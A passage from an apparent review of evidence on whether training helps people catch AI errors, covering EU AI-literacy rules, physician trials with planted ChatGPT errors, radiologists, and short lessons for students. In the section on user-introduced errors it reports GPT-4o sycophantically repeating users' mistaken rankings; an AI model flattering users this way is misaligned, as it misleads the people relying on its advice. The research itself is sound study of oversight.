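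Better use of the bank's own data would not settle the matter either. Suppose the bank also records final decisions, and the officer overruled 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, the officer might have overruled anywhere from none to 20 of those 50, a detection rate of between zero and 40%. To calculate the rate, the bank would have to know which recommendations were wrong. It often cannot learn this from ordinary business because, for example, it never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

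### Cost, variety and the missing evidence

The main argument for the Union's decision to require training but not certification is the number of people covered. Velasco and colleagues cite surveys showing that nearly a quarter of European workers use AI for work tasks, and that 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Much of this use involves tasks such as translating text or drafting advertisements, where an error may do little harm and be easy to correct. Examining all these people, and re-examining them whenever a supplier updated its model, would cost a great deal for little benefit.

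The Bundesnetzagentur argues that no single solution can suit all organisations, because their systems, risks and staff differ so much. An exam for both copywriters and loan officers would have to focus on what their work has in common, and would therefore test general AI literacy, which is only loosely linked to catching errors.

Both arguments are convincing against an exam for everyone but weaker against one for the overseers of high-risk systems. There are far fewer of these overseers, and deployers must already identify them and match them to a particular system. The cost would still matter to a small recruitment agency with one hiring tool. But the Union already requires airport screeners to pass tests and renew their certificates, so it does not object in principle to examining people whose job is to catch rare errors.

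The case against the present law is that a training record does not show whether the trained person catches errors. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, achieves Article 4's purpose, although researchers have tried short AI lessons on students and other non-experts. They suggest three reasons. Employers mostly train people to be productive with AI rather than to recognise when its output is misleading. Course sellers have no quality standard to meet. And a 2024 review that Velasco and colleagues cite found that the validated literacy tests were designed for students and the general public, seldom checked beyond basic validity and never checked across cultures.

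The European Commission's collection of good practice contains more than 40 training initiatives from companies and public bodies, according to its *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission checks the initiatives for transparency and reliability but doesn't evaluate them, and an organisation that copies one is not presumed to have complied with the duty to train.

Velasco and colleagues nevertheless oppose a certificate for now. They argue that without a validated way to measure learning, a certificate would turn box-ticking into an official credential and make untested courses look rigorous. They propose a documented assessment of competence for people who oversee high-risk systems, which the employer would review at least once a year or when the system changes. This is close to recertification, but they don't specify what the assessment should measure.

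Their objection is strong against a general certificate of AI literacy, which would need a validated scale of literacy. The bank's problem is easier because it only wants to know whether its officers catch this system's mistakes. It could give each officer 40 old applications, some with planted errors such as the misattributed payments, and count both the errors caught and the sound recommendations rejected. Forty cases would give only a rough estimate for any one officer, but they would be direct evidence of the competence that Article 26(2) requires. The Act allows a bank to run such a test but does not require it.

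## Trials of physicians who had been trained in AI

A research team in Lahore, Pakistan, has tested doctors much as the bank could test its loan officers. One written case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The doctors could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT, which proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The recommendation cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but the doctors had never received one.

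The researchers, led by Ihsan Qazi, planted this error. Bihorac (2026) takes it from the trial's supplement in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* A doctor could catch it by knowing that the antibodies and the worsening through the day point to myasthenia, or by looking for the electromyogram and finding that it wasn't there. The second way takes no special knowledge of nerve disease.

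All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The course was more than three times as long as the Army's basic course for Maven operators. The trial ran from June to August 2025. The team first reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal *NEJM AI* published it in 2026 with the same average scores.

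### Six cases and three planted errors

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use ordinary reference material, and no one had to open ChatGPT's advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says they "should be identifiable by trained doctors". Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

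| Outcome | Accurate advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the plain gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

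Both averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice to average 76.1%. On that assumption, replacing good advice with bad lowered these trained physicians' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group may never have read the bad advice.

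### No untrained group and no unaided group

The trial is often the first evidence cited on whether AI training works, but it can't answer that question because all its participants were trained. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented 11 points of damage. If they would have lost 14, the course did nothing. If they would have lost only 8, it made physicians more trusting, which is conceivable for a course that also teaches people to get more out of the tool. The published result is consistent with all three possibilities. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but that the trial can't show how much it helped. An earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*,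 enrolled 60 physicians, all of them trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to withhold it from some participants, as they have done in experiments on students and other non-experts.

The result shows that physicians can still miss errors after 20 hours of instruction. An employer who accepted the course certificate as proof that its holder catches errors would be wrong about some of these 44 people.

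A less obvious weakness of the design is that the comparison group had accurate advice rather than no advice. For example, a physician who gets 75% of cases right alone and 90% with accurate recommendations would fall back to 75% on cases with planted errors, even if she spotted and ignored every one. She would then score below the comparison group. Some of the gap between Qazi's groups may therefore reflect the loss of useful advice rather than misplaced trust, and the diagnostic scores can't separate the two. An examiner could avoid the problem by asking candidates to mark each recommendation as acceptable or not before they give their own diagnosis.

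Bihorac describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model than when they worked without AI. Bad advice can therefore be worse than no advice, so at least part of the loss in Qazi's trial was probably also a drop below unaided accuracy.

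Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate for long. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the trial may overstate how well physicians would catch them in practice. However, the physicians had only six cases in which to notice how often the advice failed, and they worked from written descriptions, with no patient to examine or question. The net effect of these conditions on the result is hard to judge.

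In Qazi's trial, physicians had to write an answer and could ignore the AI's advice. Physicians who edit AI-drafted messages start with a finished text and may be tempted to send it unchanged, which passes any error on to the patient. In a 2025 study of this task by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts. That share measures missed errors directly, so it is closer than a diagnostic score to what a certificate should report. It shouldn't be compared with the 62% calculated above to judge whether drafts are more dangerous, because the errors, tasks and physicians all differed.

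People misled by AI may not know it afterwards. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so the ratings reflected whether the chatbot had changed a student's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement. Asking candidates how critically they treated the AI's advice would therefore be a poor substitute for planting errors and counting how many they catch.

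### A traffic light for physicians who already had the training

After finding that trained physicians still followed bad advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried changing what appeared on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Everyone received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and this time both groups saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Participants needed at least 10 hours of structured training, according to the trial's registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

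One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give physicians a realistic starting expectation
- for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from the average of three language models from different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or about as large as the 14.0-point loss in the first trial. The two results don't show that the cues repaired half of that loss, because the trials used different models and different physicians. The second trial also compared two groups who both received errors, while the first compared errors with accurate advice.

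The gain means that training alone had left room for improvement. Physicians who have taken a course know that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong, but that doesn't tell them which of the six recommendations to doubt. A red light on the myasthenia case points them to one. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the light prompts skepticism, but the physician still has to do the verification and discover that the electromyogram doesn't exist. The researchers tested the two cues together, though, so the benchmark figure may also have contributed to the gain.

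Extra information on the screen does not always help. In Jabbour's study, showing clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the accuracy they had lost. The members of the public who judged facts from science articles caught far fewer errors with a second AI's explanation than with the article itself. The traffic light also came from other AI models, but it could warn users by turning red, whereas a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look better.

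The models behind the light may make some of the same mistakes even if they come from different families, and the light would then be green on a wrong recommendation. A physician who relied on the colours might check such a case less carefully than one who had never seen them. Testing for this would require planting errors that the light misses, and an examiner who certifies people on a system with warnings should include some.

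The trial is of limited help to an employer choosing between a course and a better display, because no untrained physician received the cues. The cues might have worked equally well without the course, or only because the course had taught physicians what to do with a warning. A trial with four groups (neither, course only, cues only, both) would answer the question. The result also means that a certificate has to state whether the physician was tested with the cues, because someone who passed with them might do several points worse at a clinic whose software doesn't have them.

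### Experience as a partial protection

Long practice in a specialty might protect physicians from AI errors, as might a course on AI. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested category beside each image. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

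| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Moderately experienced readers did almost no better than inexperienced ones.

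The middle columns matter most to an examiner because they show that when the suggestions were right, fewer than three points separated the least experienced readers from the most experienced. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a reliable system, or relied on ordinary performance reviews, would see hardly any difference between them and would not learn who could resist a bad suggestion until the system made one.

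The percentages don't transfer to a screening clinic. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The comparison is also with correct advice, as in Qazi's first trial, so part of each drop comes from losing the help that correct advice gives. Experience wasn't randomized either, and radiologists who stay in the specialty for many years may differ in other ways from those who have just entered it.

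Physicians also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. If physicians defer to human experts about as much as to AI systems, teaching them how language models work addresses only part of the problem. The rest may depend on how sure they are of their own reading.

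Experience may help less when the AI misses a problem than when it makes a wrong suggestion. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. A certification test that included only wrong suggestions would not detect this weakness, so some of the seeded errors should be omissions.

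Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research on AI explanations, reports that physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. This protection weakened when physicians saw the AI's answer before forming a judgement.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before the software reveals its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial of 70 clinicians. According to Bihorac, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, which was not a statistically significant difference. In 58 exchanges analysed further, the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if the AI had seen the physician's list, against 3% if it had not.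 A physician who types in a diagnosis and gets it back may mistake this for independent confirmation. Bihorac also reports an experiment with 48 physicians and recorded heart sounds, in which giving their own judgement first did not improve overall accuracy as the AI became less reliable.

Experts' skills can also decline. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their centres introduced AI assistance, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If AI caused the fall, then using the tool weakens the skill that experts need to check it and that partly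 protects them from its errors. A certificate earned before the tool was introduced would then overstate its holder's ability.

### When the system is the better diagnostician

It has become harder to assume, as everything so far does, that a physician who rejects the AI's advice is doing some good. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents imitate a panel of doctors. The system starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of diagnoses as results come in. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 notoriously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

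The physicians in the comparison could use textbooks and the internet, as CNA's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports, but they worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study did not include them. This limits what the 47-point gap on those cases shows, but the gap still largely applies to the generalist who would use the system. The advantage also doesn't depend on Microsoft's elaborate arrangement of agents, since GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases.

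Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors pressed the objection in a *JAMA* essay that August. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, asking physicians to correct it will probably make the results worse. They rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better to begin with and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

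A little arithmetic shows when they would be right. As before, p is the share of wrong outputs, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Let r be the share of caught errors that the physician replaces with the correct diagnosis. If a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis always substitutes a wrong one, then:

share correct after review = (1 − p)(1 − F) + pDr

Review improves on the AI alone only if pDr exceeds (1 − p)F. The table below applies this to 1,000 cases, with r set at 36%, roughly the rate the generalists achieved on the difficult cases.

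| AI system and reviewer | Correct before review | Correct diagnoses overturned | Errors put right | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of advice wrong; reviewer catches 70%, with 10% false alarms | 500 | 50 | 126 | 576 |
| 83.2% of advice right; same reviewer | 832 | 83 | 42 | 791 |
| 83.2% of advice right; reviewer catches 40%, with 2% false alarms | 832 | 17 | 24 | 839 |

A reviewer who clearly improves results at the error rate of Qazi's flawed group makes them worse when the system is as accurate as Microsoft's. The reviewer in the last row is no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice (d′ is about 1.8 for both), but rejects advice less readily and improves results slightly. An examination that rewarded only caught errors would pass both reviewers but give the harmful one the higher mark.

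Two of the assumptions underrate physicians. The first is that a physician who rejects the system's answer always falls back on their own diagnosis. They can instead order another test or call a neurologist, and a false alarm then wastes time and money but doesn't lose a correct diagnosis. The second is that catching an error takes the kind of diagnostic skill that the system has more of. Often it only takes a look at the file. A generalist who would solve only a third of the journal's cases can still notice that a recommendation cites an electromyogram that isn't there. Microsoft's study compared the system with physicians and did not test the two together, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice or how physicians would handle them.

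Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested physicians working with an older model, GPT-4. They gave 50 American physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little because they prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. If the second explanation is right, the main fault was underreliance, and a course that taught these physicians to be more suspicious of the model would have made it worse.

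*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI is, because it cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or own the outcome. Their argument supports having a physician decide what to do about a diagnosis, but it does not justify the physician overturning 83 correct diagnoses to fix 42 wrong ones.

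## Short AI lessons for students and other non-experts

The physician trials could not measure what an AI course adds, because everyone in them had taken one. Researchers have come closer to measuring this with students and members of the public. They give one group a lesson and another group a lesser one or none, then show both groups AI answers that are sometimes wrong. The lessons are short and the tasks are mostly puzzles, so the results don't carry over directly to a hospital or a military headquarters. But they do provide evidence on whether general AI literacy helps people who have no relevant expertise.

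### How often people accept a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants answered seven such questions and could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each one. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

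The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they opened it for only about half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% probably overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because the planted answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Some participants may have thought of ten cents themselves before the chatbot gave the same answer. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. Unlike the gap in Qazi's first trial of physicians, it can't come from losing useful advice, because the comparison group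 had no advice.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a different response to uncertainty, giving no answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle or the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that people seldom describe online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, invented an answer almost every time. Participants questioned the model live in the first experiment and saw answers it had given earlier in the others. The errors were therefore real hallucinations that the researchers had selected, whereas Shaw and Nave had instructed their model to give wrong answers.

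One of the experiments, with 843 people, also varied whether answers had consequences. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
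| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Access to the model more than doubled the share of wrong answers, which replaced both "I don't know" responses and answers that people would have got right. Payment helped a little, but on these figures the average paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while declining them all would have cost nothing. In another experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and unpaid participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

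At work, "I don't know" is often the right response to an AI draft, because the operator can then ask a colleague or open the file. A test that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not show whether a candidate ever does this.

The film questions are an extreme case. The stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly, though all failed on the vehicle. At most 10 cents depended on any answer, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up. They note that people might decline more or less often when the advice is usually right, but they did not test this.

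### Four minutes of reading

In an early experiment in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants an overview of how to prompt a language model, but this did not protect them from the model's mistakes. Researchers have since tried lessons that address such mistakes directly.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real hallucinations. The other 17 read only the text's introduction, which took under a minute. All 36 then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT-4o, and decided whether to use the answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

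The pupils who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and this difference was significant. The lesson seems to have made pupils more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers without making them better at identifying the wrong ones.

Both results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for overreliance, calculated from the published averages, runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so the text might have worked quite well or done harm. The interval for underreliance runs from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. The introduction that the control group read described ChatGPT's strengths but not its weaknesses, so some of the gap in underreliance may come from those pupils trusting ChatGPT more after reading it.

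The experiment also recorded what pupils did after rejecting an answer. In one puzzle, Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the time is 12:00, so the clock must show 12:05. ChatGPT started from 11:55 and got everything after that wrong. Half of the 36 pupils accepted its answer, and only one of the 18 who rejected it found the right time. Across the four puzzles where ChatGPT's answer was wrong, pupils who rejected it solved the puzzle 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

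Underreliance therefore hurt these pupils' results a lot. When they rejected a right answer, they could no longer choose it, because the researchers had removed it from the options. When they rejected a wrong answer, they usually replaced it with another wrong one. If the chatbot improved until only 10% of its answers were wrong, and the pupils' rates stayed the same, the group that read only the introduction would get about 742 of 1,000 puzzles right, and the group that read the full text about 585. A pupil who accepted every answer would get 900 right. People who can rework a problem freely would lose less from underreliance, but as models improve, indiscriminate suspicion compares worse with accepting every answer.

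### Telling people to be sceptical

A simpler lesson tells people not to trust the system. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried this with 131 people in Germany and online. Participants either sorted invented shapes into two types or sorted pictures into real and AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers actually generated the advice themselves. It was right about 90% of the time at first, and they then lowered its accuracy in steps to 45% before restoring it.

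All participants learned that the AI could make mistakes. Half also read that they should stay cautious, that people can often sense an error, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This cautioned group followed 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group. The cautioned group also gained slightly less from right advice, measured as the improvement in d′ over their unaided performance. Results favoured the sceptical instruction in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

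The study compares a mild warning with a stronger one, so it can't show that warnings are useless. Participants read the instruction once before judging 216 images, and many may have stopped thinking about it. Bo, Wan and Anderson's disclaimers, which appeared alongside the advice, did reduce overreliance.

Warnings may do more to keep people from learning an AI's errors than to keep them from accepting those errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated system that was wrong about one kind of sample. People who were warned misclassified 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for people who were not. In a second phase, the figures were 15% and 24%, so the warned group seems to have picked up less of the system's bias. Participants who never had the system's help misclassified only 4% and 6%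 of the same kind of sample.

### Practice and feedback

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils heard how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then discussed faulty answers together and practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the exercises resembled the later test.

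Two days later the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers gave them a suggested prompt for each problem. Three of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer. A control group took the same test without the workshop.

| Outcome | Workshop (76 pupils) | Control (40 pupils) |
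|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts was not significant, so the workshop did not clearly cause the underreliance that Puppart and Aru found. Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Clerc and colleagues used d′ to measure how well each pupil told good prompts from weak ones. The workshop group scored higher, 0.53 against 0.28, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act on a doubt. Control pupils' answers scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils' answers showed no such drop.

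These results need caution because the researchers could not assign individual pupils at random. The timetable determined which group each class joined, and one class may have been better at science. The analysis covers 116 of the 162 pupils who began, because 27 attended the workshop but missed the test and another 19 did not finish it. Pupils in the workshop group had to attend on two days to be counted, while control pupils had to attend on only one, so the workshop group may contain a higher share of diligent pupils. A test after two days also cannot show how long the effect lasts, which would matter for setting a renewal date.

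Feedback is another form of practice, and Shaw and Nave tested it in their third experiment, with 450 people online. One group had no lesson about AI, but earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%.

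The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. The paid group also did much better on a question without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), which suggests that they were working harder in general. They still followed most of the wrong advice. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people who got feedback often saw that it had failed. At a real error rate of 1%, they would mostly see that the system had been right, so a trainer who uses feedback should probably plant errors much more often than they occur at work.

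### Errors that start with the user

Besides making its own mistakes, a language model may repeat one in the user's question. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this tendency with 60 adults who had little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this for two scenarios before a lesson and two after it.

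People who began with a worse ranking got worse advice. For every four additional items a user included that experts would have left out, the model's recommendation contained, on average, about one more wrong item. The more of the user's mistakes the model repeated, the worse the final ranking was. The user may feel reassured by the agreement, like the physician who types in a diagnosis and gets it back.

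Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 participants general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. After this training, GPT-4o was much less likely to give a wrong item the same rank the user had given it. But it repeated the users' wrong items about as often as before, and their final rankings were no more accurate. Even the improvement is uncertain. At the start, users and the model had agreed more closely on the ranks of wrong items in this group than in the other group, so some of the later fall may be a return towards the average.

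As in the physician trials, every group received training, so the study tests only what the specialised video added. It also identifies a mistake that users introduce when they write the question. An exam in which candidates mark prepared outputs as right or wrong can't test for this mistake, because the candidates don't write the questions. Testing for it would require candidates to converse with a working system.

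### Why the results differ

The rates below are from the experiments that recorded both kinds of mistake about answers. These rates and the d′ values come from group averages. The tasks differ too much to compare one experiment with another, so the useful comparison is between the two rows of each pair. For Peters and Scharlau, a rejection means that the participant's answer differed from the advice. For Shaw and Nave, the rates cover only questions on which people opened the chat.

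| Experiment and group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
| Puppart and Aru: full literacy text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.4 |
| Peters and Scharlau: neutral instruction | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Peters and Scharlau: sceptical instruction | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Shaw and Nave: no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
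| Shaw and Nave: payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

The small sample alone could explain the Estonian result. With 36 pupils and four wrong answers each, the experiment would have detected only a large benefit. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the German result, because 131 people judged 216 images each and the two groups' rates hardly differed.

More teaching time may help, as a comparison of the four-minute lesson in Estonia with the two-hour lesson in France suggests, but it is clearly neither necessary nor sufficient. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In Qazi's study, planted errors still made physicians less accurate after 20 hours of teaching.

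The researchers also measured different things. The French pupils had the full exercise on paper, so they could notice a weak prompt by comparing it with the page. The workshop had also taught them something close to asking a follow-up question. The Estonian pupils had nothing to compare ChatGPT's answer with, so they had to solve the puzzle themselves to check it. An operator with a patient's record or a credit file is in some ways closer to the French pupils, which is a reason for optimism about training people to check. However, Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, so their workshop can't show that people learn to compare an AI's answer with the file.

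The remaining difference is between reading and practice. Information about AI may change how willing people are to reject its answers, while practice teaches them what to do when they doubt one. The Estonian readers rejected more answers but then mostly guessed, whereas the French pupils could write a better question. This is only a plausible explanation, because the French lesson was also longer, took place in a group and was followed by a different test. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to give one class two hours of reading and a second class two hours of exercises, then test both on the same wrong answers.

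Puppart and Aru attribute the overreliance partly to fast thinking. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. The extra time may therefore have been a sign of doubt rather than a cause of better judgement, and if an employer gave staff only more time per draft, they might reject more good drafts as well as more bad ones.

### Why people cannot grade themselves

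Asking people how well they work with AI would be much cheaper than testing them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) examined how accurately people judge their own performance. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 law-school admission problems with ChatGPT-4o and then estimated their score. On average, they scored 13.0 and estimated 16.5. A second study with 452 people, which paid for accurate estimates, gave similar results.

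Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also reports, as a surprising finding, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data in the first study support a weaker claim. Participants rated their own AI literacy on three scales, and only the scale for technical understanding was significantly related to overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Both measures depend on self-ratings, so some of the correlation may come from people who rate themselves generously on everything. The study gives no reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it undermines the idea that people who call themselves AI-literate can be trusted to judge their own work.

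Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, found that self-rated AI literacy did not predict behaviour either. Fifty computing students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot whose suggestions contained planted errors in six cases. Students who rated their AI literacy higher were no better at avoiding overreliance or underreliance, but those who rated their programming knowledge higher made better choices overall, mainly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. In France, Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their final scores.

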